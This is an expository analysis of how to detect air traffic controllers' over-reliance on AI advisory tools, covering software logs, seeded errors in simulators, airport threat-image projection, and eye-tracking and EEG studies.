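Software can record what a controller did before accepting an advisory, which a workload rating can't show. But each click or pause has several possible explanations, and a good tool is wrong too rarely in ordinary traffic for the records to show which explanation is right. Researchers can therefore run simulations with seeded errors, which are advisories they have deliberately made wrong or left out.

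### What the software can record

Much of the data needed to detect over-reliance already exists. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight of AI systems, that air traffic control systems log every action controllers take, including what they say to pilots and supervisors. A controller who receives a recommendation can accept it, override it, modify it, ask someone else to verify it, or temporarily switch the function off.

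| Record | What it may indicate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | The controller agreed | The controller may not have checked |
| Modified | The controller examined the advice and improved it | The change may be a habit, made without looking at other traffic |
| Rejected | The controller caught an error | The controller may have preferred another sound solution |
| Quick response | No verification | The controller may already have had the same plan |
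| Information opened before accepting | Verification | The controller may not have taken it in |
| Later correction | The controller accepted bad advice and then noticed | The pilot may have been slow to turn, or the traffic may have changed |

Whether a controller followed an advisory depends on the instruction the aircraft received, which the button press may not reflect. Many of the Delft participants pressed "accept" or "reject" mainly to take control of an aircraft. A controller might also dismiss an advisory to clear the screen and then give the pilot the same instruction by radio.

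Response times are more useful when a controller's times on sound advisories are compared with those on wrong ones. A controller who takes 5 seconds over sound advisories and 15 over wrong ones is probably reacting to the evidence, like the life-support students who caught the wrong diagnosis, while one who takes 5 seconds over both probably isn't.

Records of opened information can reveal checking only if the display hides the information until someone opens it. A radar screen displays aircraft C's altitude all the time, so a controller can check it without leaving a record. A designer could hide the altitude behind a click, but the extra work might discourage checking. Even a complete record of clicks would not prove that someone had taken the information in, as the life-support experiment showed.

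### Why the acceptance rate fails

Suppose a tool gives 1,000 resolution advisories, and 10 are wrong because they would leave a conflict unresolved or create a new one. A careful controller follows the 990 correct advisories and rejects the 10 wrong ones, for an acceptance rate of 99%. An inattentive controller never looks for other traffic. He rejects 10 correct advisories because he dislikes climbs and follows all the rest, including the 10 wrong ones, so his acceptance rate is also 99%.

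| | Advice correct | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Followed** | Careful: 990; inattentive: 980 | Careful: 0; inattentive: 10 |
| **Not followed** | Careful: 0; inattentive: 10 | Careful: 10; inattentive: 0 |

In the right-hand column, the careful controller followed none of the wrong advice and the inattentive controller followed all of it, which is the difference that matters for safety. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, likewise defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

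*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) reports that researchers have not agreed on a normal acceptance rate, and it describes several ways to define an excessive one. Under one definition, people over-rely if the share of advice they accept is larger than the share that is correct. The inattentive controller does not meet this definition, because he accepts 99% of the advice and 99% of it is correct. Under another, people over-rely if they accept wrong advice more often than correct advice. He narrowly meets this one, because he accepts 100% of wrong advice and 98.99% of correct advice, but a controller who accepted everything would not.

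The left-hand column matters as well, because a controller who rejected every advisory would never follow a wrong one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that tests of how well people use AI must measure both whether they catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. The second is harder to score in air traffic control than in a task with one right answer, because a controller may reject one sound solution in favor of another.

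### What the controller would have done alone

Following a wrong advisory is not over-reliance if the controller would have made the same mistake without it. If aircraft C is hard to spot at 37,000 feet, some controllers working without the tool would also clear aircraft A to climb to that level.

Let *f* be the share of wrong advisories that controllers follow, and *u* the share of the same situations in which they make the same mistake without the tool. The advice has then added *f* − *u* to their error rate. The share of cases in which the tool misled someone who would otherwise have avoided the mistake is

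misled share = (*f* − *u*) / (1 − *u*)

This assumes that anyone who would have made the mistake without the tool also makes it when the tool recommends it. Suppose controllers receive 20 wrong advisories and follow 10 of them, so *f* is 50%. Without the tool, they would have made the same mistake in 4 of the 20 situations, so *u* is 20%. The tool therefore misled them in 6 of the 16 situations they would have got right, or 37.5%.

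In the 2021 experiment with pairs of aircraft, participants were wrong 27% of the time when the aid was wrong and 11% of the time without it. By this formula, the aid misled them in about 18% of the cases they would have got right on their own. The raw figure of 27% would have overstated their over-reliance by about half.

A more direct method is to record each person's decision before showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls it over-reliance when someone changes a correct decision after receiving wrong advice, and correct self-reliance when they keep it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures relative self-reliance, the share of initially correct decisions that people keep after receiving wrong advice. In the example, they kept 10 out of 16, or 62.5%, and the remaining 37.5% is the misled share.

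*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* points out that nobody can tell whether a person relied on the advice when it matched the decision they had already made. With a good tool, the two would match in most cases.

Asking controllers to decide first also prompts them to search the traffic, when the test is meant to find out whether they still search unprompted. A simulator study can avoid this by giving the same traffic to controllers who have no tool and using their errors to estimate *u*. But the result describes a group, so it can't show how far the tool misled any one controller.

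### Conflicts the tool misses

When a detection aid misses a conflict, it gives no alert, so the software has no controller response to log. Anyone looking for over-reliance therefore has to work out from the traffic which conflicts existed.

| | Tool flagged the conflict | Tool missed the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Controller dealt with it** | Heeded the alert, or had found the conflict already | Caught the tool's miss |
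| **Controller overlooked it** | Ignored or failed to notice the alert | Possible omission error |

Here *f* is the share of the tool's missed conflicts that controllers also overlook when using it, and *u* is the share of the same conflicts that they overlook without it. If they overlook 8 of 20 with the tool and 3 of 20 without it, they missed 5 of the 17 conflicts they would otherwise have caught, or 29%, because the tool did not flag them. The comparison must use the same conflicts, because a tool may tend to miss those that people also find difficult.

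A simulator can also estimate how late a controller found a conflict, based on when the controller first gave an instruction to either aircraft or first tested a new route for one of them. But the controller may have noticed the conflict five minutes earlier and chosen to wait, or may have turned an aircraft for another reason and removed the conflict by luck.

Most of the evidence disappears in live traffic because once a controller has turned an aircraft, the recorded tracks no longer contain the conflict. Someone has to reconstruct where the aircraft would have gone. Actual losses of separation are easier to find, and software at American en route centers has long reported them. Under the FAA's *En-Route Operational Error Detection Program (OEDP)*, staff recorded each automatic alert, decided whether it was valid, and investigated the valid ones.

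The FAA later installed a similar system for traffic near airports. But the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts to Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) found that FAA staff investigated only cases in which aircraft had kept less than 70% of the required distance. Where the minimum was 3 miles, they would not have investigated two aircraft that passed 2.5 miles apart. Even investigating every loss of separation would have missed a controller who noticed a conflict very late but turned an aircraft just in time, because no loss would have occurred.

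### How many wrong advisories a test needs

Suppose a service provider wants to show with 95% confidence that a controller follows fewer than 5% of wrong advisories. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of following none of *n* wrong advisories would be 0.95 to the power *n*. The provider needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4

The controller must therefore receive about 60 wrong advisories and follow none of them. A tool that gives 40 advisories an hour and is wrong once in 200 produces a wrong one every five hours. The test would then take about 300 hours, or 15 weeks for a controller who uses the tool 20 hours a week. If the tool were wrong only once in 2,000 advisories, the test would take about 3,000 hours, or nearly three years.

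If a controller follows one wrong advisory, the number of wrong advisories required in the test rises from 59 to 93. Even a good controller, who follows only 2% of wrong advisories in the long run, has just a 30% chance of following none of 59.

Serious over-reliance would be apparent much sooner. A controller who follows half of all wrong advisories has a 97% chance of following at least one of the first five, which would take about 25 hours to occur. Ordinary records can therefore help find controllers who have almost stopped checking, although they can't quickly show that a controller is safe.

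A provider could reach 60 sooner by pooling data from different controllers, but the result would be an average across the group. If 57 controllers follow no wrong advisories and three follow all of them, the average is 5%.

All these calculations assume that someone knows which advisories were wrong. In live traffic, an advisory the controller rejected never gets tested, and one the controller accepted may look sound because a later instruction corrected it. Staff would have to replay the traffic to identify the wrong advisories.

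### What airport security has learned from planted errors

Planting targets to test people who watch screens is an older practice than airport X-ray screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to 1964, when the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed people monitoring radar or inspecting industrial products. In 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* described the FAA's plan to use a system called threat image projection at American airport checkpoints. The system inserts a picture of a gun, bomb or knife into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices.

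Airports usually project fake threats onto the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of bags, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analyzed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether the software added it. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the fake threat.

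The researchers examined how many projected threats it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than from chance. On average, a reliability of 0.7 required 125 projected threats per screener, and 0.8 required 214. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for a first indication or for comparing groups, but strongly recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining.

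These numbers are for ranking people, whereas the 60 wrong advisories would show only that one controller's rate is low. They depend on how much screeners differ. As scores at the airport rose toward 90%, the differences between screeners shrank, and the number needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first six months to 189 in the last six. A provider testing controllers would have to calculate its own numbers.

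In nearly 1,200 covert tests, people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with higher projection scores were more likely to find the items. But screeners overall found 79% of them, a lower rate than for projected threats. Similarly, a controller who catches 90% of seeded errors might catch less than 90% of the tool's real errors.

Some projected threats are too easy to recognize as tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. The study warns that screeners might start looking for the flaws instead of the threats.

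A seeded advisory that turned an aircraft straight into the nearest other aircraft would be unrealistic. Realistic errors would copy the ways tools fail in service, such as using a flight plan that includes a climb the pilot has not been told to make, or leaving a third aircraft out of the calculation.

### Why seeded errors belong in a simulator

A checkpoint can safely insert false threats because the software removes each one before anybody has to act on it. In air traffic control, if the software recommended climbing A into C's path as a test, the controller might give the instruction and the pilot might begin the climb before anyone could stop it. Hiding a real alert would be just as dangerous, because it would remove a safeguard from two aircraft that needed it. Even if a supervisor cancelled every test in time, the tests would still take attention that other aircraft needed, and the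 controller might hesitate over the next genuine alert.

In a simulator, a provider can seed errors in one advisory in 20 and collect 60 errors in 30 hours, which would take 300 hours in ordinary traffic. But controllers would soon notice that the tool was wrong ten times as often as usual, and would probably check its advice more carefully than on an ordinary shift, as the life-support students did after a single failure.

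Airports welcome that effect, and use false threats partly to keep screeners alert to objects that rarely appear. But Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see false threats may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it hasn't inserted one. Covert tests with real objects help prevent this.

The best seeding rate depends on the purpose. Seeding many errors in one session shows how well a controller can judge the tool's advice when alert to its mistakes. To measure ordinary habits, a provider could give each of 60 controllers a single seeded error after several uneventful sessions. If none followed it, the provider could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of similar controllers would do so in that situation. Controllers should know in advance that the tool can be wrong, but not when a test is coming.

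Providers may already have an opportunity to test reliance with seeded errors. Gaube and colleagues report that a change to an air traffic control system often has to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before it enters service. If the tool gave hardly any wrong advice in that time, the absence of incidents would be little evidence about reliance. Seeding a few errors would make the simulation much more informative.

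### Following one controller over several weeks

Controllers work at different speeds and have different habits, so a controller's record is easier to interpret when compared with their own earlier record than with a colleague's. The record also needs to be split by traffic load. The invented figures below show how often one controller opened the view of traffic at the suggested level before accepting an advisory.

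| | Light traffic | Heavy traffic | All advisories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 270 of 300 (90%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Week 8 | 90 of 100 (90%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |

The overall rate has fallen by 20 points because the controller had busier shifts, even though their behavior at each traffic level did not change. An overall rate can also hide a real decline. If traffic had stayed as it was in week 1 and checking in heavy traffic had fallen from 50% to 20%, the overall rate would have dropped only from 80% to 72.5%.

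Small weekly changes in the rate are weak evidence of a real change, because a rate of 50% measured over 100 advisories in heavy traffic has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research center, describes a study of projected threats in which airport screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when workload was high. An average over the whole shift might not have shown this decline.

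Workload ratings are more useful when combined with these records. In the earlier example, a provider flagged 53 sessions because controllers' effort ratings had fallen sharply, but checking had lapsed in only 8 of them. Suppose the records also show that controllers opened less information in 6 of those 8 sessions and in 5 of the other 45. The provider could then concentrate on those 11 sessions, 6 of which would be real lapses, though it would miss the other two lapses.

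Recording should begin before the tool is introduced, and at least one measure should be collected the same way before and after. Reported errors by American controllers rose by 53% between the 2009 and 2010 fiscal years, from 1,234 to 1,887, and the FAA attributed most of this to better reporting. The Inspector General disagreed in part, because errors had also risen by 39% at the en route centers, where software had been detecting them for years. Without that consistent measure, it would have been much harder to tell whether controllers were making more errors or just reporting more.

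### Looking for unusual acceptance patterns

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose watching operators' decisions for signs of trouble. Their example, inspired by a real incident in December 2023, is an invented AI tool that helps controllers schedule a runway. In that incident, a busy controller missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency.

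They represent the controller and the software as two linked loops, each observing the situation, interpreting it, deciding and acting. They ask how each exchange of information between the two could fail. For example, the recommended landing order might keep changing, or the controller might not be able to understand it in time. They then trace the consequences. A controller who repeatedly receives incomprehensible recommendations may begin to ignore them (disuse) or may accept them without understanding them.

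Larwood and colleagues suggest "ongoing monitoring of operators for unusual decision acceptance patterns" as one possible remedy, but they don't define an unusual pattern or report a trial. Their analysis still helps in deciding what to monitor, because it shows that the same fault in a tool can lead some controllers to accept more of its advice and others to accept less. If half of them raise their acceptance rate from 80% to 95% and the other half lower it to 65%, the average stays at 80%.

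Deciding what counts as unusual is hard. If a provider compares each controller with colleagues, and everyone has gradually stopped checking, the one who still checks will stand out. Comparing each controller with their own previous week will miss slow drift, because a response time that shrinks by 2% a week falls from 12 seconds to about 4 over a year without any sudden change. A fixed baseline from the first months with the tool would reveal that change, though the controller may also have become quicker through practice.

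Gaube and colleagues assign the analysis of accepted and rejected recommendations to AI developers and data scientists, who use it to find faults in the software. If controllers had stopped checking, a wrong recommendation that nobody rejected could look like a good one, and a developer who retrained the software on those decisions could reinforce the error. Their framework, like that of Larwood and colleagues, is a method of analysis. They applied it to air traffic control on paper and did not test whether monitoring would detect over-reliance among working controllers.

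### Surveillance, blame and gaming

Controllers have good reasons to object to a system that records every pause. After an accident, a log of an advisory accepted in three seconds would look damning, even if the controller had accepted hundreds of others just as quickly without harm. Gaube and colleagues warn that people assigned to oversee AI can become scapegoats for the failures of designers and organizations. When traffic leaves too little time to verify every advisory, quick acceptances may be due more to staffing than to the controller.

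Aviation has some experience collecting evidence about errors without punishing the people who made them. According to AIN's *FAA Changes Controller Error Reporting* (2009), the FAA stopped including controllers' names in its error reports in 2009, although the facility involved would still know who they were and could arrange training. A year earlier, the FAA had started the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), under which controllers report their own mistakes and other safety problems.

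The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Long Term Success of ATSAP Will Require Improvements in Oversight* (2012) describes how the program worked. Analysts removed identifying details from each report. A committee of three, representing FAA management, the controllers' union and the FAA's safety oversight office, then had to agree whether to accept it. If the committee accepted it, the FAA could not discipline the controller, but the committee could recommend training.

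By the end of 2011, the program had collected more than 41,000 reports. About half of those about specific events described something missing from the FAA's official database. That suggests controllers will disclose a great deal when they feel safe. But to avoid exposing a controller to local managers, the committees did not check the accuracy of reports about events they believed management didn't know about. One manager who asked for data on his own facility couldn't use what he received because the times and working positions had been removed.

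The same deletions would ruin a study of over-reliance, because researchers need the time and position to work out how busy the controller was. A provider could instead replace each name with a code that only a joint committee could trace. The provider could then follow one controller over several weeks, though at a small facility anyone with the duty roster might guess who it was.

ATSAP also protects people who choose to report, whereas logging would be automatic, so controllers would need a separate agreement about who could see the records, how long the provider would keep them, and whether managers could use them in discipline. The agreement would also have to deal with exceptions. ATSAP excluded gross negligence, but the committees found it so hard to agree on what this meant that the FAA and the union added another test, whether someone "knowingly introduced an unacceptable level of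 risk". The inspectors thought that was subjective too. The test would be especially hard to apply to a controller who had gradually stopped checking without noticing.

Controllers may also learn to make their records look good. If managers judge them by the information they open, they can open a window and close it unread. If managers set a minimum response time, they can wait before clicking. Speed targets are also harmful. Gaube and colleagues note that productivity goals can reward people for accepting AI output quickly. Seeded errors are harder to cheat if they look like real ones, because the controller has to catch them.

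Managers can manipulate records as well. The Inspector General found in 2005 and again in 2008 that managers at the Dallas/Fort Worth radar facility had deliberately misclassified controllers' errors as pilots' mistakes or as non-events, which kept the facility's error count down. The FAA later moved investigations from individual facilities to three regional offices. This made the investigators more independent, but it left only 16 of them to do work that at least 300 people had previously done part-time or more. Managers at 15 of the 25 facilities the inspectors visited or contacted worried that the regional offices lacked the staff or local knowledge to investigate properly. Someone reviewing acceptance records from a distance would have a similar problem, because a controller who knows the sector well may have a sound reason for accepting an advisory in three seconds.

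## Eye tracking and brain measures of controllers working with automation

An eye tracker can record a controller's glances at the radar, which a software log can't. If a tool suggests climbing aircraft A to 37,000 feet, the tracker can show whether the controller looked at aircraft C, already at that level, before accepting. Brain recordings are less specific. They may show that a controller is overloaded or losing alertness, but they can't show which advisory the controller failed to check.

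### What researchers infer from each signal

An eye tracker records where on a screen someone is looking. When the gaze rests on one spot for long enough, researchers call it a **fixation**. *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection* (Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues, 2025) sets the minimum at a tenth of a second. Fixations on radar data are evidence of verification only if people are thinking about what they are looking at. The eye-tracking study *Attention Distribution While Detecting Conflicts between Converging Objects* calls the strong version of this assumption the eye-mind hypothesis.

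Pupils widen with mental effort, and people tend to blink less when they have a lot to watch. Pupils also respond to light, so Navia and colleagues tested people in a windowless room with constant lighting. Pupil size would be much harder to use as a measure in a control tower with large windows.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Software separates the signal into frequency bands, including theta (roughly 4 to 8 cycles a second), alpha (8 to 12) and beta (12 to 30). As a task gets harder, theta activity tends to rise at the front of the head and alpha activity tends to fall toward the back. Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) combined these two changes into a measure of workload in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*. Vigilance is the ability to stay alert through a long, monotonous task.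 As it declines, alpha and theta activity rise and beta activity falls, according to Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019) in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*. More theta can therefore accompany either hard work or drowsiness, and researchers have to use the other bands and the position of the electrodes to tell them apart.

Neither index measures reliance on a tool. A controller may accept advice without checking it in the afternoon rush, when the workload index is high, or on a dull night shift, when the vigilance index is low. A controller may also be alert and comfortably busy with a storm 80 miles away while ignoring a pair of aircraft for which the tool's advice is wrong.

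### Looking too little, and looking without finding a solution

Navia and colleagues recruited 24 university students with no air traffic experience. Each worked six 16-minute scenarios, with either six or twelve aircraft at a time and three levels of complexity. They had no advisory tool, so the experiment is about missed conflicts rather than reliance on software.

The students reported more workload, blinked less and had larger pupils when handling twelve aircraft. Their average pupil size rose from 3.41 to 3.44 millimeters. The standard deviation between students was 0.32 millimeters, about ten times that increase, so a single pupil measurement is almost useless for judging how hard someone is working. A provider would have to compare each controller's pupils with their own earlier measurements in the same light.

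According to the paper's summary, blink rate and pupil size accounted for up to 94% of the variation in workload. This figure seems to refer to a correlation of −0.94 between the number of blinks and the students' workload ratings, which, when squared, would account for 88% of the variation. The correlation is also based on only six points, one average for each scenario. The students blinked least in the scenarios they found hardest, but this doesn't show how well blinks would reveal one controller's workload in a particular minute.

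The results on individual conflicts are more relevant to verification. In the easier conflict, two aircraft would lose separation after 140 seconds without intervention. Only eight students prevented it. They looked at the two aircraft for an average of 36 seconds in total, compared with 16 seconds for those who failed. The harder conflict involved three aircraft and gave students 240 seconds. Either 11 or 13 of the 24 solved it (the paper gives both numbers). Those who failed looked at the aircraft for an average of 82 seconds, compared with 69 seconds for those who succeeded, although that difference could be chance. Navia and colleagues think most of the students who failed had noticed the conflict but had not worked out how the three flights affected one another.

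A monitoring system that raised a warning whenever someone had looked at a conflicting pair for less than 25 seconds would have caught most of the failures in the easier conflict and almost none in the harder one. It would probably also raise many needless warnings about professionals, who may see within a few seconds that the pair will conflict.

The life-support students who opened every reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis also looked without understanding. Combining eye-tracking and EEG signals might eventually help detect this. *Distinguishing Target and Non-Target Fixations with EEG and Eye Tracking* (2025) describes attempts to tell whether people searching a realistic scene were looking at their target or at something else. Classification was correct 70.8% of the time using fixation length and 72.5% using the better set of EEG features. A similar method might one day distinguish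 a controller who recognizes C as a problem from one whose eyes merely pass over it, but at that accuracy it would misjudge more than one look in four.

Eye tracking also works better for resolution advisories than for conflicts a detection aid has missed. When a tool suggests a climb, software can list the aircraft near the new level and check whether the controller looked at each one. When the aid misses a conflict, the software can't identify which two aircraft the controller should compare.

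One way around this is to monitor attention to every aircraft. In one mode of Di Flumeri and colleagues' system, the display highlighted any aircraft that had flown 1.5 nautical miles since the controller last looked at it. At the speed of A and B, that takes about 11 seconds. A controller with fifteen such aircraft would have to look at a different one every three-quarters of a second to avoid all the highlights, and could do so without comparing the paths of A and B.

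Eye trackers can also fail for technical reasons. *Designs and Algorithms to Map Eye Tracking Data* reports a test with ten certified controllers at the FAA's medical institute, who had a decision support tool on a second screen. The researchers had to discard the data from the first five because of problems with the eye tracker and the simulator.

### A simulation in which the automation malfunctioned

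*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (Borghini, Latrach and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing whether brain signals can reveal over-reliance. The "human performance envelope" is the range of conditions in which a person still performs acceptably. Twenty professional controllers in Toulouse took part, and the researchers analyzed the 17 whose data were usable.

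Each controller worked one 24-minute scenario with more than fifteen aircraft and up to three conflicts at once. For the first eight minutes they had a high level of automation, including a conflict solver that made small changes to aircraft speeds and put a clock symbol on the label of each aircraft it was handling. For the next eight minutes they worked without these tools, with roughly the equipment controllers use today. In the last eight minutes the tools came back but malfunctioned. The solver marked aircraft as being handled when it had not resolved the conflict, and the conflict detection aid listed conflicts that made no sense.

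The false clock symbol is a good test of over-reliance. If it appeared on B's label, a controller who checked would see that B was still flying at 480 knots, while one who relied on the symbol would move on to other aircraft and leave A and B in conflict.

But Borghini and colleagues do not report how many of the malfunctions the controllers noticed, or how quickly. They also did not test whether brain activity was different before a controller missed a malfunction, so the study provides no evidence that EEG can predict a miss.

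Researchers used EEG to calculate workload, attention, stress, vigilance and effort every second. They estimated how well the recent values of each measure predicted the others, and combined the results into the area of a five-sided figure. A larger area meant the measures were more closely connected, which the researchers expected to accompany good performance. On average, artifacts such as muscle movements spoiled about a fifth of the EEG data, and the researchers filled the gaps with estimates.

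To measure performance, they displayed a question every minute asking whether the controller was satisfied with how he or she was managing the traffic. The controller answered on a scale from 1 to 5. An expert observer also rated each eight-minute phase from 1 to 5. The researchers combined these into one score:

performance = (expert's rating / controller's rating) × (1 / seconds taken to answer)

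This formula can give much worse work a higher score. If a controller answers in four seconds and both ratings are 5, the score is 0.25. If the response time is the same but the expert's rating is 2 and the controller's is 1, the score is 0.5. The formula also lowers the score of a controller who rightly ignores the question for ten seconds to deal with a failed conflict solver.

The performance score, the two sets of ratings and the EEG area did not differ significantly between the three phases. Borghini and colleagues suggest that controllers try to do their best whatever the situation. The controllers may also have caught the malfunctions and dealt with them, or missed some without realizing it and remained satisfied with their work. With only 17 people, the study could also have missed a real difference.

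The EEG area correlated moderately with the performance score (0.5), averaging 0.11 at the controllers' best moments and 0.07 at their worst. But only 16% of the worst moments came in the malfunction phase, compared with 42% in each of the other two phases. If the score had captured trouble with faulty automation, one would expect the malfunction phase to have the largest share.

The design would have made over-reliance hard to study even with a better score. Every controller went through the phases in the same order, so the effects of the malfunctions can't be separated from those of practice and tiredness. The controllers had also just spent eight minutes working without the tools, which may have made them more attentive when the tools came back. In the 1993 flight simulation, people using automation with constant reliability began to miss more of its failures than people using automation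 with varying reliability only after about 20 minutes.

### Using brain signals to switch automation on and off

In **adaptive automation**, software changes how much it does according to the person's state or the situation. Aricò and colleagues tested it with twelve students finishing their three-year controller training in Toulouse. Each student worked two 15-minute scenarios, in which five minutes of easy traffic built up to five minutes of hard traffic. In one scenario, extra support switched on whenever the EEG workload index rose above a threshold set for that student. In the other, the software calculated the index but did not use it.

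The support highlighted the aircraft whose pilot was speaking, made the last-minute conflict alert more noticeable, and hid both non-critical alerts and aircraft that were not going to enter the sector. It did not suggest instructions. It came on more often in hard traffic than in easy traffic, and it reduced the workload index in hard traffic. The students also completed routine actions on the display faster with the support. Their NASA-TLX ratings were lower with it, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.068).

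These results suggest that the support was useful, but they don't show that using EEG to trigger it was. Aricò and colleagues didn't test support that was always on, or support that came on when the number of aircraft passed a limit, which would be much easier to measure than EEG.

Di Flumeri and colleagues did the reverse, reducing automation when the controller seemed to lose vigilance. Fourteen professional Italian controllers supervised simulated traffic around Munich in two 45-minute runs. At its highest level, the automation resolved conflicts itself, and the controller had little to do but watch. In one run, the software checked the EEG vigilance index every five minutes. If vigilance had been mostly low, the software returned some tasks to the controller, highlighted predicted conflicts for the controller to resolve, and asked questions about the traffic.

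The index classified 60% of the time as low vigilance with fixed automation and 39% with adaptive automation. With adaptive automation, controllers also looked at new aircraft slightly sooner but made fewer fixations, 4.3 a second compared with 4.6. The researchers interpret this as a sign of more careful looking, because rapid glances may not involve much thought. That may be right, but if fewer fixations can mean better monitoring, fixation counts alone aren't enough to judge how well a controller is checking.

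The researchers could not measure performance, because at the highest level the automation did everything. They also acknowledge that showing the timing mattered would require a third run, with automation changing at random times. Giving a bored controller something to do every so often might work just as well.

The index's calibration makes the improvement harder to interpret. Before the experiment, each controller watched automated traffic for 15 minutes. The software treated the first five minutes, which included two questions about the traffic, as high vigilance and the last five as low vigilance. The adaptive run also included questions whenever automation was reduced. The index may therefore have risen partly because answering questions produced brain activity like that in the first part of the calibration, whether or not the controller was watching the traffic better.

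### What the accuracy figures mean

An accuracy figure depends on what the software had to distinguish and on whose data the researchers tested it.

| Study | Accuracy | What the software distinguished | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aricò and colleagues | 75%, give or take 10 points | Easy and hard traffic | Other parts of the same person's six-minute calibration |
| Sebastiani and colleagues | Up to 84% | High and low vigilance | Later runs by the same person in the same session |
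| *Distinguishing Target and Non-Target Fixations with EEG and Eye Tracking* | 72.5% | Looks at a target and at other objects | The same person; results for new people were at least as good |

Aricò and colleagues divided each student's calibration data into ten parts, trained the software on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until they had tested it on every part. Their two-second samples began an eighth of a second apart, so neighboring samples were nearly identical. If some of these neighbors were split between the training and test data, the 75% figure is too high.

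The 84% comes from Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, which reanalyzed data from ten of the Italian controllers. They trained the software to distinguish the first and last five minutes of the calibration run, then tested it on the two longer runs. This is a better test because it used separate recordings. But the software may have learned to recognize how long someone had been sitting there, since many things besides vigilance change over a session, such as electrodes drying out and people getting hungry. The 84% is also the accuracy at the threshold that worked best on the test data, whereas in service someone has to choose the threshold beforehand.

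Sebastiani and colleagues checked a similar index against behavior in a separate experiment. Thirteen students pressed a key whenever a red circle appeared on a screen. They reacted more slowly when the vigilance index fell, but the correlation was only −0.24, so the index accounted for about 6% of the variation in a person's reaction times. The task was also far simpler than air traffic control.

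Both figures from air traffic simulations come from testing the software on the same people, and on the same day, as it was calibrated. Brain signals vary between people, and the electrodes sit in a slightly different place each time someone puts on the cap. The results for target fixations show that software can work on people whose data it was not trained on, at least for some tasks. Until someone shows this for controllers' workload or vigilance, a provider would have to assume that each controller needs a calibration run before a shift, lasting six minutes with one method and 15 with the other.

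Sebastiani and colleagues found that, for the controllers, an index based on only two EEG channels did about as well as one based on the full set of electrodes, which would make such a system more practical. In the students' task, however, the two-channel version was significantly less accurate than the full one.

### Help that arrives when there is no time to check it

Suppose a provider used an EEG workload index to decide when a controller should receive resolution advisories. If the index were 75% accurate for both high and normal workload, and the controller were overloaded for 10 minutes in an hour, the advisories would be on for 7.5 of those minutes and off for the other 2.5. They would also be on for 12.5 of the 50 minutes of normal workload, so most of the help would come when the controller didn't need it.

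The support would also come on late, because Aricò and colleagues averaged their index over 30 seconds to keep the support from switching on and off too often. If a controller's reading jumped from 0.2 to 0.8, the average would take 14 seconds to pass the study's typical threshold of 0.48. In that time, A and B would get more than two miles closer.

The main problem is that the controller receives the advice when checking it is hardest, and a faster and more accurate index would not solve this. Suppose a controller verifies 90% of advisories in quiet traffic and 30% in a rush. If the tool gives 30 advisories in quiet periods and 10 in busy ones, 10 of the 40 go unchecked. If all 40 arrive in busy periods, 28 go unchecked. The controller would then also have little chance to learn how often the tool is wrong, because they would see its advice only when they had no time to judge it.

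IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, point out that most adaptive systems act only after workload has risen. They tried to act earlier by counting decisions that solved one conflict but caused another, since these create more work later. After one, two or three such decisions, depending on the setting, their software gave resolution advisories for 30 seconds. Each advisory took effect automatically after 15 seconds unless the participant rejected it.

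That time limit makes the problem worse. If an advisory takes 20 seconds to verify, the aircraft will start to turn before the controller has finished checking. The output is also no longer strictly an advisory.

The eighteen participants, all students and staff at Delft, accepted about 85% of the advisories. On the most sensitive setting, they caused fewer new conflicts and had fewer last-minute alerts than when they worked by hand. Yet their workload ratings did not improve, and they reported more frustration. Some said the software interfered with their plans, for instance when they had knowingly put two aircraft on conflicting paths, intending to turn one again later. The experiment did not include deliberately wrong advice, so it can't show whether participants would have caught it.

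Hiding information during a rush carries a different risk. In Aricò and colleagues' system, the software removed aircraft it judged irrelevant to the sector. If it wrongly removed C, a controller checking a climb to 37,000 feet would not see it on the display. Eye tracking wouldn't reveal the problem, since the controller might have looked carefully at everything on the screen.

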